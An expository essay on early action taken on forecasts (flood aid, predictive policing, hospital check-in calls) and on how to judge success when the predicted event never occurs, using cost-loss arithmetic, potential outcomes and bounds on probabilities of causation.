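# Acting on predictions before the event, and judging success when the event never happens

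## What it means to act on a prediction, and why the absence of the event proves little

Early action is action that people take before an event because a forecast shows it is likely. Examples include moving families out of a valley before a flood, sending a patrol car to a street where a computer model predicts burglaries, and phoning a discharged patient whom a hospital's model ranks as likely to return within weeks. Aid agencies, police forces, hospitals and schools all take early action, and many of their forecasts now come from statistical models trained on past records.

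People usually act on a prediction to prevent something bad or to reduce the harm it does. This makes success hard to recognise. If police patrol a street where a burglary was predicted and none happens, they may have deterred a burglar, or nobody may have been planning a burglary there.

### From forecast to outcome

Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues (2015) proposed in *Forecast-based financing* that donors set money aside in advance and release it automatically when a forecast reaches an agreed value. Humanitarian agencies call this kind of aid anticipatory action, and the agreed value the trigger. A forecaster issues a probability, for example that rainfall in the next 24 hours will exceed a certain amount. If the probability reaches the trigger, a named organisation has the money and must carry out a measure chosen beforehand. A flood may or may not follow before the forecast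 period ends.

The choice of measure depends on how much time there is and how strong the forecast is. A seasonal forecast leaves time to clear drainage canals, while a few hours are enough for a flood drill. A drill wastes little if no flood follows, so a fairly weak forecast can justify one, but an evacuation needs a much stronger forecast. Deciding how strong a forecast should trigger a measure means weighing the cost of acting against the loss it would prevent.

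Predictions do not always lead to action. Forecasters predicted the heavy rain behind the 2010 Pakistan floods several days ahead, but the forecasts triggered no humanitarian action, and the floods affected 20 million people. Eleven months of early warning preceded the 2011 famine in southern Somalia. For several of those months, donors had covered only 47 per cent of the main appeal; within two months of the famine declaration, they had exceeded the original request. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) mentions a trial in which randomly chosen employment caseworkers were given a tool for picking the best programme for each jobseeker and mostly disregarded it. Liu and colleagues conclude from cases like this that introducing a prediction into an institution is itself an intervention, and that evaluators should look at the decisions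 and outcomes that follow as well as at accuracy.

The standard way to score such a system crosses two yes-or-no questions, whether anyone acted and whether the event occurred:

| | Event occurs | Event does not occur |
|---|---|---|
| **Action on a forecast** | Hit (a) | False alarm (b) |
| **No action** | Miss (c) | Correct rejection (d) |

The hit rate, a/(a+c), is the share of events that a warning preceded. The false alarm ratio, b/(a+b), is the share of warnings that no event followed. In one set of British case-study areas that Coughlan de Perez and colleagues discuss, flooding followed 9 of 36 advisories, so an agency that acted on every advisory would have acted in vain three times out of four. Lowering the trigger catches more floods but also produces more false alarms.

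The rows of the table can record either warnings or actions. Weather services generally count warnings, while Coughlan de Perez and colleagues count forecasts that led to action. By the second method, Pakistan in 2010 is a miss, although the forecast itself was a hit. The columns record whether the event occurred. For a flood, this can be observed directly, provided that "event" means the water and not the damage (a flood that runs through an empty town is still a flood). In other settings, the column is harder to assign because the action in the top row may itself have determined whether the event occurred.

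### Changing the damage and changing the event

*Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes prediction from causation with two toy cases. One official sees clouds and must decide whether to take an umbrella, which requires only a good prediction of rain. Another faces a drought and must decide whether to pay for a rain dance, which depends on whether dancing causes rain.

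Their formal version takes Y as the event, X₀ as the action and π as the payoff. The effect of the action on the payoff then splits in two:

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) · (∂Y/∂X₀)

The term ∂π/∂X₀ is the direct value of the action, given the weather. An umbrella is more useful the harder it rains, so its owner wants a forecast. The product on the right is the value of the action's effect on the weather. An umbrella doesn't affect rain, so ∂Y/∂X₀ is zero and so is the product. A rain dance can affect the outcome only by changing whether it rains, so ∂π/∂X₀ is zero and only the product remains.

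Few real actions leave the predicted event entirely unaffected. The main worked example in the same paper concerns hip and knee replacements among older Americans. The operation is painful and recovery takes months, so it benefits only patients who live long enough afterwards, and the useful thing to predict is death within the year. Kleinberg and colleagues chose this problem as a case of pure prediction, but they still had to leave out the 1.4 per cent of patients who died in the first month, because the surgery itself may have caused some of those deaths.

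An evacuation is like an umbrella in that it protects people but has almost no effect on whether the event happens. In late January 1995, meltwater and prolonged rain made the Rhine and the Meuse rise very high. According to *Thirty years later* (2025), an anniversary account by the Dutch water authority Rijkswaterstaat, the Rhine at Lobith stood at 16.68 metres on 30 January, against a usual range of 7.2 to 12 metres. The land behind the river dykes lies up to four metres below flood level. People feared the dykes would fail because, according to Savenije (1996) in *Water and the Netherlands. Friends or Foes?*, administrative and political delays had left long stretches below the planned standard of one failure in 1,250 years. On 31 January and 1 February the residents left. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues put their number at about 200,000, and Rijkswaterstaat at more than 250,000, along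 with a million animals. No dyke failed, and by about 5 February the water had dropped enough for people to go home.

Coughlan de Perez and colleagues cite this as a case of acting in vain. They can do so because cars leaving a polder don't affect the dyke around it, so the dykes would have held even if everyone had stayed at home. In this one respect we know the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened had the decision been different, and the evacuation belongs in the false alarm cell.

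The high water came without breaching the dykes, but that does not mean anyone made a mistake. Mackie (2023), in *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note from University College London's Warning Research Centre, writes that "properly constructed warnings are not falsified when the risk does not materialise", and compares them to fire insurance on a house that never burns. Given how high the river was and how weak the dykes were, leaving looks like a sound decision whether or not the dykes held.

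Unlike the evacuation, one part of the Dutch operation could affect whether the flood happened. At Ochten, the dyke along the Waal, a branch of the Rhine, began to shift, and hundreds of soldiers reinforced it with sandbags. It held, but that doesn't show whether the soldiers saved the whole region behind it or whether the dyke would have held anyway. If they did save the region, the evacuation was in vain only because the sandbagging worked.

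Cases like Ochten are common in policing. Suppose a model marks 100 blocks in an invented city as likely to see a burglary on a Friday night. A patrol passes through every one, and burglars strike in 10. The table shows 10 hits and 90 false alarms. Perhaps burglars would have struck in 30 of the blocks and the patrols deterred them in 20, in which case the forecast was decent and the patrols were very good. Or perhaps burglars would have struck in only 10 anyway and the patrols deterred nobody. The records would be the same either way. Better patrols would even make the forecast look worse. If they had deterred burglars in all 30 blocks, the model would have a false alarm ratio of 100 per cent, and the police chief might well cancel the contract.

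The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) examined Geolitica, a crime-prediction product earlier sold as PredPol, in Plainfield, New Jersey. The software had made 23,760 predictions there in about ten months of 2018, each for a box roughly 500 feet across. If an officer visited a box and no crime followed, the reporters could not tell a wrong prediction from a deterred crime, so they excluded all 129 predictions with a visit from their main analysis. Of the 5,722 remaining predictions of robbery or aggravated assault, 32 matched a reported crime, or 0.6 per cent. Officers had visited another 44 such boxes, and no matching crime occurred in any of them. At a rate of 0.6 per cent, the expected number of matching crimes in 44 boxes is about a quarter of one, so zero is the likely result whether or not the officers deterred anybody.

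The Markup could discard the visited boxes only because Plainfield hardly used the software; officials there said that any visit to a predicted location was a coincidence. A department that followed its predictions would leave few boxes unvisited, and those would probably not be typical. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) describes the same problem in hospitals. Many hospitals use a fixed rule to decide who gets help after discharge, such as a check-in call for every patient above a certain risk score. Scoring a model on all patients then introduces outcome bias, because the calls have changed who returns, while scoring it only on patients who got no call introduces selection bias, because those are the low-risk patients.

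Calling patients can bias a model's score as well as add noise to it. Suppose one model is especially good at identifying the patients whom a call helps most. Those patients get their calls and stay well, and the model scores lower for having ranked them high. Chen and colleagues prove that averaging the scores from patients with and without the intervention can, under certain conditions, put the worse of two models ahead. The hospital can avoid this problem by testing the models on a randomly chosen holdout group that gets no calls, though those patients go without the help.

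### Four readings of a non-event

On any one of the 90 quiet blocks in the invented city, a burglar may have turned into the street, seen the patrol car and given up for good. That would be an averted event, one that would have occurred without the action and did not occur with it. It is also possible that nobody planned a burglary there, and that the model marked the block because of a run of break-ins last year by a man who is now in prison.

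The burglar may also have seen the police car and gone two streets over, or come back on Saturday. In that case, the block had no burglary on Friday, but the city had as many burglaries as it would have had anyway. Whether this counts as success depends on the area and period measured. Similarly, if a hospital's target is to prevent readmission within 30 days, a patient who returns on day 31 is recorded as a success.

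The last possible explanation is luck. Suppose a burglar did set out for the block and his van broke down on the way. The patrol made no difference, as in the case where no harm was coming, but here the forecast had identified a real danger, and on most such nights the burglary would go ahead. Any accurate probability below 100 per cent implies that the event will sometimes not happen. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues give the example of a hurricane with an 80 per cent chance of landfall, which misses one time in five even though the forecast is sound.

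The readings matter because they point to different next steps. If the patrols averted a burglary, the city has a reason to keep them, and if no burglary was coming, it has a reason to repair the model. If the burglar moved, the city should count crimes over a wider area and a longer period before deciding. Luck is the most dangerous case because the threat remains. The Dutch seem to have read 1995 largely in that way. Rijkswaterstaat calls it a "near disaster" and says that it and the high water of 1993 led to the Room for the River programme, which widened floodplains to lower water levels. The Dutch would have had little reason to pay for the programme if they had concluded that the flood was never coming.

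### Two potential outcomes, one observation

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gives every case, or "unit", two potential outcomes. For a city block u, Yₜ(u) is the outcome if the patrol comes and Y꜀(u) is the outcome if it does not, with 1 for a burglary and 0 for none. The effect of the patrol on that block is Yₜ(u) − Y꜀(u), which is −1 if the patrol averted a burglary and 0 if it changed nothing. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same block on the same night, a problem Holland named the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

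Each cell of the two-by-two table therefore mixes two sorts of case:

| What the record holds | What the other decision might have led to |
|---|---|
| Action, event (hit) | The same event, or no event because the action brought it on |
| Action, no event (false alarm) | No event either, or the event that the action averted |
| No action, event (miss) | The same event, or no event because action would have stopped it |
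| No action, no event (correct rejection) | No event either, or an event that action would have set off |

When the action cannot affect the event, the two potential outcomes are equal and only the first possibility in each row remains. This applies to the Dutch evacuees and the dykes if we assume that leaving does not strengthen a dyke. We have to assume it because nobody has seen February 1995 with everyone at home. Holland illustrates this kind of assumption with a light switch. If I flick it and the light comes on, I feel sure that it would otherwise have stayed dark, but I would feel less sure if it had been flickering by itself all evening. The assumption about the dykes is about as safe as this kind of assumption can be, but no comparably safe one is available for burglars and patrol cars.

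The notation also partly separates the four readings. For an averted burglary, Y꜀ is 1 and Yₜ is 0. A burglary that moved two streets over has the same values if the unit is the block, but both values are 1 if the unit is the whole city. For a harm that was never coming and for a lucky escape, both values are 0, so even someone who could see both outcomes for that one night could not tell the two apart. They differ in risk, which is how often a burglary would follow over many nights like this one.

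Having many cases also partly solves the problem. Holland's "statistical solution" estimates the average effect over a population instead of the effect on a single unit, using some units to learn about Yₜ and others to learn about Y꜀. Suppose the invented city patrolled a random half of its 100 marked blocks. Chance variation aside, there would be 5 burglaries in the patrolled half and 15 in the other if the patrols were effective, and 5 in each half if they were useless. The city could then estimate how many burglaries its patrols prevent, though it still couldn't tell which ones.

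A performative forecast influences the outcome it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives two hospital examples. One is a self-negating forecast, which makes its own outcome less likely. A model flags a patient as likely to be readmitted, staff follow up, and the patient stays well at home. The other is a self-fulfilling forecast, which makes its own outcome more likely. A model predicts that a patient will die, doctors withdraw life-saving treatment in favour of supportive care, and the patient dies. The first forecast is recorded as a false alarm although staff prevented the readmission, and the second is recorded as correct even if treatment would have saved the patient.

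## When a forecast is worth acting on: the arithmetic behind early disaster aid

Disaster aid is the easiest setting for working out when a forecast justifies action, because giving people cash and water purification tablets does not affect the rain.

### Trigger, money, measures and a duty to act

The International Rescue Committee (IRC), an aid organisation, started a pilot of anticipatory action in Nigeria in October 2021. According to IRC (2023), it worked with local communities and Nigerian weather and water agencies on a data platform that estimates the probability of flooding. When the probability reached a set threshold, households in the flood zone of Adamawa state received cash 14 days before the flood was expected, to spend on whatever they thought they would need.

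In pilots in Togo and Uganda, described by Coughlan de Perez and colleagues, the Red Cross chose its measures by considering what would happen if it acted and no flood came. An agency that buys water purification tablets ties up money it could have used elsewhere, but if a flood does come, the tablets may prevent deaths from cholera. The Red Cross also had to decide how often to pay for the same measure, since sandbags that last three months don't need replacing when a second forecast reaches the trigger a few weeks later.

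Getting organisations to commit to acting on a forecast may be the hardest part. In England and Wales, 86 per cent of the emergency responders who received trial alerts of extreme rainfall in 2008 and 2009 called them useful, but only 59 per cent reported doing anything in response. Officials who act before a flood that never comes tend to get the blame. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues therefore want each organisation to write down the forecast level that triggers action, the measure to take, its cost and the person responsible, and to act every time the forecast reaches that level. The plan then already allows for the cost of false alarms.

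In 2025, agencies activated plans like these 146 times in 54 countries. They released almost $120 million and reached 9.6 million people, according to Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory action reached 9.6 million people in 2025* (2026), which draws on the agencies' own figures. The 9.6 million include people who received only a warning. In its notes to *Anticipatory Action in 2025*, the hub advises against using the figures to calculate a cost per person.

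| Year | Activations | Money released (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 47 | 53.8 |
| 2023 | 98 | 198 |
| 2024 | 121 | 110.7 |
| 2025 | 146 | almost 120 |

The figures for earlier years come from the Anticipation Hub and from PreventionWeb's *Anticipatory action in 2024*. Activations have tripled since 2022, but agencies released less money in 2025 than in 2023. Part of the jump between 2022 and 2023 reflects a change in how the hub collected its data, according to Development Initiatives' *Falling short?*. Much of the agreed funding is also not released. In 2024, active plans had 248 million dollars in agreed funding, more than twice what agencies released that year.

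Anticipatory aid receives less than half a per cent of humanitarian funding, according to *The Price of Preparedness* (Labeille and Kirby, 2026). In 2024, a negotiating group of donors and aid agencies called for at least 5 per cent.

Six United Nations agencies launched a joint Disaster Risk Financing Platform on 12 November 2026 at COP31, the UN climate conference in Antalya, Türkiye. It aims to secure more than 3 billion dollars in risk financing and protect 75 million people by 2030, according to FAO's *UN launches Disaster Risk Financing Platform at COP31* (2026). Pre-arranged finance, including money for use after a disaster, makes up less than 2 per cent of humanitarian financing. The platform has already helped UNICEF, the UN children's agency, and OCHA, the UN aid coordination office, insure their anticipatory programmes. UNICEF's Gernot Laganda says in Global Issues' *New platform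 aims to get money moving before disaster strikes* (2026) that insurance keeps money available "even in a year when several disasters come at once".

Suppose an agency covers ten districts, and the forecast for each reaches the trigger about one year in four. The agency will pay out two or three times in a typical year. If it holds enough money for four payouts, it will still run short in about 8 per cent of years, and more often if one El Niño (a periodic warming of the Pacific that shifts rainfall in many countries) sets off several triggers together. Holding more would reduce that risk but leave most of the money unused in most years.

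### The cost and loss rule

Coughlan de Perez and colleagues compare two average costs to find out whether a trigger is worth having. Over *n* occasions when a forecaster could issue a forecast, such as *n* rainy seasons, an agency that acts whenever the forecast probability is at least *p* will have *a* hits, *b* false alarms, *c* misses and *d* correct rejections, where *a* + *b* + *c* + *d* = *n*.

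Acting costs the agency C. If it acts and the event does not happen, it incurs an extra ΔC, perhaps from returning supplies to the warehouse or from damage to its reputation. If the event happens and nobody has prepared, the loss is L.

| | Event occurs | Event does not occur |
|---|---|---|
| **Action on a forecast** | C | C + ΔC |
| **No action** | L | 0 |

Over the n occasions, the agency's policy costs C for every warning, ΔC for every false alarm and L for every miss. Without the policy, every event would cost L, and there are a + c events. Dividing both bills by n gives the average per occasion, and acting on the forecasts is worthwhile if

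L·(a+c)/n > C·(a+b)/n + ΔC·b/n + L·c/n

Missed events cost L whether or not the agency has a forecast system, so L·c/n drops out of both sides. It helps to write R for a/(a+b), the share of warnings that an event follows, which is one minus the false alarm ratio. A little algebra then gives

R > (C + ΔC) / (L + ΔC)

If acting in vain costs nothing extra, this becomes R > C/L. A measure that costs a fifth of the loss pays for itself if more than one warning in five comes true. Flooding followed a quarter of the British advisories in the previous section, so any measure that cost less than a quarter of the damage it prevented would have been worth taking after every advisory.

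The agency has to take R from past floods, because the probability in the forecast may refer to something other than flooding. A British advisory meant a 10 per cent chance that rainfall would exceed a set intensity, while flooding followed 25 per cent of the advisories in the areas studied. Even a perfectly calibrated forecast, one whose stated probabilities match observed frequencies, would give only the chance of heavy rain here, and the agency would still have to work out the chance of a flood.

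ΔC can easily dominate the result. British emergency responders said that if fewer than 70 per cent of alerts came true, they could do little more than raise awareness. Suppose a measure costs 200 dollars and would prevent a loss of 1,000. If acting in vain adds no extra cost, R need only exceed 20 per cent. To justify a 70 per cent threshold, each false alarm would have to cost an extra 1,667 dollars, more than the loss the measure would prevent. That figure could be reasonable for an official who risks losing his job, but it is hard to defend as a cost to the public.

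A trigger can also pass the test without being the best one available, because R averages over strong and weak forecasts. Suppose that half of an agency's warnings carry a 40 per cent chance of flooding and the other half only 10 per cent. R is then 25 per cent, and if acting still costs 200 dollars and prevents a loss of 1,000, acting on all the warnings is better than ignoring them all. But acting on a weak warning means spending 200 dollars to avoid an expected loss of 100, so the agency should raise the trigger and act only on the strong ones.

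### A hazard that strikes one year in five

*Playing the long game* (MacLeod, Kniveton and Todd, 2021) uses the same rule with ΔC set to zero. In its main example, a hazard strikes one year in five on average, acting costs 200 dollars, and the hazard causes a loss of 1,000 dollars if no one has acted. The forecast system has a hit rate of 80 per cent and a false alarm ratio of 40 per cent.

About 20 events would occur in 100 years. The system catches 16 and misses 4. The 16 hits are 60 per cent of all warnings, so there are about 26.7 warnings, of which 10.7 are false alarms. The warnings cost 26.7 × 200 = 5,333 dollars and the misses cost 4 × 1,000 = 4,000 dollars. The total is 9,333 dollars over the century, or about 93 dollars a year.

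Never acting costs an average of 200 dollars a year, because 20 events in 100 years cost 1,000 each. Always acting also costs 200 a year. Acting on perfect forecasts would cost 40 a year, because the agency would pay only in the 20 years with an event. The imperfect system saves 107 dollars a year, compared with 160 for a perfect one.

Never acting and always acting cost the same here because MacLeod and colleagues set C/L equal to the frequency of the hazard. At that point neither fixed policy has an advantage, and a forecast is worth most. Changing only the cost of acting gives a less flattering picture:

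| Cost of acting | Never act, per year | Always act, per year | Act on the forecast, per year | Saving over the cheaper fixed policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 dollars | 200 | 100 | 67 | 33 |
| 200 dollars | 200 | 200 | 93 | 107 |
| 400 dollars | 200 | 400 | 147 | 53 |

If the measure is very cheap, the agency might as well take it every year, as people do with vaccinations. If it is expensive, acting on a forecast is less likely to be better than doing nothing. An agency could recover some of the saving by lowering the trigger for cheap measures and raising it for expensive ones.

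### How long a sound system can look like a failure

Average savings over a century are of little use to a manager who has to report after three years. A hazard with a one-in-five chance of occurring each year has about an 11 per cent chance of not occurring at all in a decade. In a decade without the hazard, even a perfect forecast saves nothing, and a good but imperfect one may lose money on a false alarm or two.

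To find out how long the wait might be, MacLeod and colleagues simulated 1,000 centuries of weather. For each century, they generated 1,000 series of warnings, giving a million histories for each level of forecast skill. At the skill level in the example, a warning precedes 80 per cent of events, and a false alarm occurs in about 13 per cent of years without an event. They then counted how many forecasts passed before the system became cheaper than never acting and stayed cheaper.

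In the example, 95 per cent confidence took about 20 forecasts, or 20 years at one seasonal forecast a year. Most of that time is spent waiting for the first hit. A hit saves 800 dollars, which pays for four false alarms, but hits come in only 16 per cent of years. The chance of going without one is 17 per cent over ten years and falls to about 5 per cent after 17 or 18. The Togo and Uganda pilots ran from 2012 to 2018. A six-year pilot that made one decision a year at this level of skill would have a 35 per cent chance of ending without a hit.

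With a hit rate of 40 per cent and a false alarm ratio of 60 per cent, it takes at least 50 years to reach the same confidence. The system still saves money on average, costing 160 dollars a year against 200 for never acting. MacLeod and colleagues found about this level of skill in real forecasts of very wet March to May seasons in Kenya, issued by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The October to December rains are much easier to predict because they depend strongly on conditions in the Indian and Pacific oceans.

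A policy of always acting is even harder to beat with confidence. Missing a disaster costs the agency 800 dollars more than acting would have, and it takes four years of correctly not acting to save that much. To be 95 per cent certain of doing better than always acting, the agency needs a nearly perfect hit rate.

Estimates of a seasonal forecast's skill are also imprecise. The Kenyan scores come from forecasts for the 40 years from 1981 to 2020, which can contain only about eight one-in-five-year seasons. If the system had caught one more of the eight, its hit rate would have been 12.5 percentage points higher.

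Agencies can shorten the wait by making more decisions. Forecasters issue many cyclone forecasts in a season, so an agency learns much faster from a cyclone programme than from a drought programme. An agency that runs the same scheme in many districts also collects hits sooner, although districts that share a drought do not count as separate trials. A programme that covers one district with one forecast a year may well lose its funding before its record is long enough to be useful. MacLeod and colleagues warn that a few misses and false alarms soon after the start could destroy trust in a system that would have paid for itself in 20 years.

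### Turkana: the cost of being ready

In Turkana, in northern Kenya, an eight-person IRC team spent six months preparing to send cash ahead of a drought or flood. The team assessed needs, registered 1,300 households and followed government forecasts. The indicator never reached the threshold for sending cash, no disaster came and no household received money. The programme cost about 112,000 dollars, and Labeille and Kirby ask whether that money was wasted or was a worthwhile premium for the option to act.

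As it stands, the cost and loss rule covers only what an agency spends once a forecast reaches the trigger, which donors call "fuel" money. It leaves out the money for plans, registration and monitoring, which they call "build" money. A quiet season without a warning, such as Turkana's, therefore costs zero in the table. To include build money, one would have to add a fixed yearly cost to the right-hand side of the inequality, and a trigger that passes the test without this cost could fail with it.

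The 112,000 dollars come to about 86 dollars for each registered household. Whether that is worth spending depends on how often the forecast would reach the trigger and how long the preparations last. Suppose, for illustration, that the trigger in Turkana fires in one season out of five. If the IRC had to repeat the six months of work every season, it would spend about 431 dollars per household on preparation for each time the trigger fired. Getting cash before a drought would have to be worth at least that much more to a family than getting help later. If the lists and plans stayed usable for all five seasons with little upkeep, the figure would drop to about 86 dollars.

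Gaus, Steets and Kröner (2026), in *Getting Ahead of Humanitarian Crises*, found that reuse of this kind is often missing. They evaluated the German government's funding for anticipatory action, drawing on 152 interviews and on field visits in Ethiopia, Kenya and Mozambique. They conclude that acting early is usually cheaper than responding late, but that the saving depends on the size of the activations and on whether agencies can scale them up and reuse their plans. These conditions were only partly in place in the cases they reviewed. They also found the links between build money and fuel money were often weak, so a district can have a finished plan but no guaranteed money to carry it out.

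Money spent on the premium in Turkana could instead buy food for people who are already hungry in other emergencies. Humanitarian funding fell by 20 per cent in 2025, and donors met only 35 per cent of the needs in UN-coordinated appeals, according to Knowledge4Policy's *Global Humanitarian Assistance Report 2026* (2026). This shortage is a good reason to demand cheap and reusable preparation, but a weaker reason to give up on preparation altogether, since some of those emergencies would have cost less if someone had acted earlier.

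So "premium" seems the better word for Turkana if the IRC or someone else can reuse the work. If the registration lists go out of date instead, most of the money bought six months of cover at a high price. The absence of a drought in those six months barely affects this judgment. The IRC's *Testing Iterations of Anticipatory Cash Models to Improve Climate Resilience* lists a cost analysis in Kenya of "the cost of not triggering", the figure missing from the rule.

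### What has to be true for the rule to work

The rule needs a figure for the loss, L, which is hard to estimate. It also uses the same L for every event, although a flood that reaches the roof does far more damage than one that reaches the doorstep. *Confidence-Sensitive Anticipatory Responses to Cyclone Kenneth* (Bradley, Frigg and Meltzer, 2026) reports an OCHA estimate that a dollar of anticipatory action could bring up to seven dollars in avoided losses and added benefits. A measure that prevented losses of seven times its cost would be worth taking even if only one warning in seven came true, but if it prevented losses of only twice its cost, half the warnings would have to come true.

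L should also be measured against what would otherwise have happened, which in most disasters includes some aid arriving later. Humphrey and Kurtz (2026) note in *Early Aid, Livelihood Protection, or Both?* that early trials of anticipatory cash compared it with no aid at all, while newer ones compare it with aid after the shock. Where late aid is likely, an L taken from the older comparison will make early action look better than it is.

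In the table of costs, a hit costs only C, which assumes that the action prevents the whole loss. MacLeod and colleagues handle this by leaving unavoidable losses out of L. An agency that forgets to do so can make a large error. Suppose the 200-dollar measure in the worked example prevents only half of the 1,000-dollar loss. Each of the 16 hits then also costs 500 dollars in damage, and the yearly expense rises from 93 dollars to 173. If the measure prevents less than a third of the loss, the agency would do better to ignore the forecast.

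The bill also combines the agency's spending, about 53 of the 93 dollars a year in the example, with the 40 dollars that families lose in missed events. A donor that looks only at its own accounts will see no cost in never acting. The saving of 107 dollars goes almost entirely to people in the flood zone, who have no say in the donor's budget.

R is uncertain too, and forecasters often use several models that disagree. Bradley and colleagues tested a decision tool that accounts for this uncertainty. They compared the alerts it would have given before Cyclone Kenneth, which struck Mozambique in April 2019, with the alerts and actions at the time, and found that even moderately cautious decision-makers could have acted earlier. This is encouraging, but a tool that gives earlier alerts may also give more false ones, and a test on one cyclone that did strike cannot show how many.

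The rule also assumes that action cannot change the hazard. On its left side, a + c is the number of events that would occur if nobody acted, but the agency takes that number from years in which it did act. The two numbers are the same for drought, which a cash transfer cannot prevent, but may differ for burglary, which a patrol can deter. In the invented city of the previous section, patrols visited 100 marked blocks and burglars struck in 10. Suppose a patrol costs 15 per cent as much as a burglary. With R at 10 per cent, the rule suggests that the police chief should stop the patrols. But if the patrols had deterred another 20 burglaries, every 100 patrols would cost as much as 15 burglaries and prevent the losses from 20, so the chief should continue them. To apply the rule correctly, the chief would need to know how many burglaries there would have been without the patrols.

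## What can be known about a single event that did not happen

A randomised trial would give the police chief his missing number. But however large and well run the trial was, he still would not know which quiet blocks would have had crime without the patrols, because of Holland's fundamental problem of causal inference.

This hardly matters for most budget decisions, since the chief pays for all the patrols together and needs to know only their total effect. It matters when someone asks about one case, such as whether a nurse's call kept a particular patient out of hospital. Holland describes a way to learn about a single case, which he calls the scientific solution. A technician who has seen an instrument give the same reading all week can fit a new part, watch the reading change and attribute the change to the part. She has to assume that the old reading would have continued and that her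 earlier tests did not alter the instrument. These assumptions are rarely justified for patients. A man who returned to hospital within a month last time, when nobody phoned him, may be sicker now, or he may have learned to take his pills.

### Counting the averted cases

Suppose a hospital runs a large randomised trial of check-in calls. Within a month, 40 of every 100 patients who get no call return to the hospital, compared with 10 of every 100 who get one. The hospital wants to know how many of the 90 called patients who don't return would have returned without the call.

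Every patient is one of four types, depending on what would happen with a call and without one. The trial gives only the totals, and more than one mix of types fits them. These are the two extremes, per 100 patients:

| Type of patient | Calls never cause a return | Calls cause as many returns as the totals allow |
|---|---|---|
| Returns without a call, stays home with one | 30 | 40 |
| Returns either way | 10 | 0 |
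| Stays home either way | 60 | 50 |
| Stays home without a call, returns because of one | 0 | 10 |

The first row holds the averted returns, which make up between 30 and 40 of the 90 called patients who stay at home. If the hospital knows nothing else about one of the 90, the probability that the call prevented a return is between one third and four ninths.

Pearl named this quantity the probability of necessity in 1999, and Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out its exact limits. Write x for the action and y for the non-event, with x′ and y′ for their absence. The probability of necessity, PN, is the probability that y would not have occurred without x, given that both x and y did occur. If chance alone decided who got the action, then

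max[0, P(y|x) − P(y|x′)] / P(y|x) ≤ PN ≤ min[P(y|x), P(y′|x′)] / P(y|x)

For the calls, P(y|x) is 0.9, P(y|x′) is 0.6 and P(y′|x′) is 0.4. The lower limit is (0.9 − 0.6)/0.9, or one third, and the upper limit is 0.4/0.9, or four ninths. Tian and Pearl show that these limits are sharp, so a bigger trial of the same kind would reduce chance error but would not narrow the gap between them.

If we assume that the action never causes the event, the last row of the table is zero and the probability is exactly one third. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity. It seems safe for some actions but is doubtful for phone calls, because a nurse who hears about a swollen leg may tell the patient to come in when he would otherwise have ignored the swelling. The visit may be good for the patient, but the hospital still records a readmission.

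One third is a low figure for a programme that cuts readmissions by three quarters. American courts have often held an exposure responsible for a person's illness if it more than doubles the risk, since the probability of necessity must then be above one half. Under the same test, a call would not count as the reason any single patient stayed home, because the calls raise the chance of staying home only from 60 to 90 per cent, a ratio of 1.5. Even a call that worked every time would have averted a return for only 40 per cent of the patients who stayed home, since the other 60 per cent would not have returned anyway. People often have good reason to act on risks well below one half, especially when acting takes little money or effort. In most cases where the event then does not happen, it would not have happened without the action either, assuming that the action never causes the event.

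Blame is easier to assign than credit. Of every 100 patients who were not called, 40 returned, and a call would have kept between 30 and 40 of them at home. So when the hospital skips a call and the patient comes back, the probability that a call would have prevented the return is at least 75 per cent. An administrator who looked only at single cases would find strong evidence against the nurses who failed to phone and weak evidence in favour of those who did.

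### Learning more about the case

Kuroki (2012) derives narrower limits in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* by using measured characteristics of the people in a study. Suppose 40 of every 100 patients in the trial are very ill. Of these, 36 return without a call and 10 return with one. Among the 60 healthier patients, 4 return without a call and none with one. The totals are the same as before, but the call now accounts for at least 26 of the 30 very ill patients who stay home after a call (87 per cent), and for only 4 of the 60 healthier ones (7 per cent). The limits for the whole group narrow from 30–40 averted returns to 30–34.

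One third was therefore an average over people whom the hospital had not yet told apart, not a property of any particular patient. The better a forecast separates high risks from low ones, the more an evaluator can say about each non-event. Even among the very ill, however, nobody can identify the few who would have stayed home anyway.

Records of who chose the action can also help. Tian and Pearl describe a hypothetical lawsuit over a drug that may have killed a patient. In a trial, 16 of every 1,000 people given the drug die, against 14 of every 1,000 without it. Outside the trial, 2 of the 1,000 people who choose the drug die, as do 28 of the 1,000 who avoid it. By the trial's figures, 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if nobody had taken the drug. The 28 deaths among those who avoided it account for all of these. The two users who died would therefore have lived without the drug,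 so the probability of necessity is 100 per cent. The trial alone, read in the usual way, would have given an estimate of 12.5 per cent.

They admit they contrived the numbers, and real data will seldom be so tidy, but the method also applies to prevention. If nurses are good at picking the patients who need a call, a month without a return is more likely to mean the call prevented one when a nurse chose to make it than when it was assigned at random. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) also tightens the limits, by using incomplete knowledge of which factors influence which.

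### The fielder and the wall

When there are several safeguards, people can disagree about who averted an event even when they know exactly what would have happened otherwise. Philosophers call this problem preemptive prevention. In the standard example, from McDermott's *Redundant Causation* (1995), a fielder catches a ball heading for a window, but a thick, high wall stands between him and the window. The question is whether he saved the window, given that the wall would have stopped the ball anyway.

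*Causation as Influence* (Lewis, 2004) sets out both answers to whether the fielder saved the window. One can say yes, because the fielder stopped the ball before it reached the wall. One can also say no, because the wall would have protected the window whatever the fielder did.

The "no" seems to rest on whether the outcome would have been the same anyway, a test that fails in simpler cases. In an example that Collins discusses in *Counterfactuals, Causation, and Preemption*, Suzy breaks a bottle with a rock while Billy stands by, ready to throw his own if she doesn't. The bottle would have broken without her, but she plainly broke it. Collins, Hall and Paul (2004), in *Counterfactuals and Causation*, warn against confusing what guarantees an outcome with what causes it. The wall did nothing that day, although it guaranteed that the window would survive.

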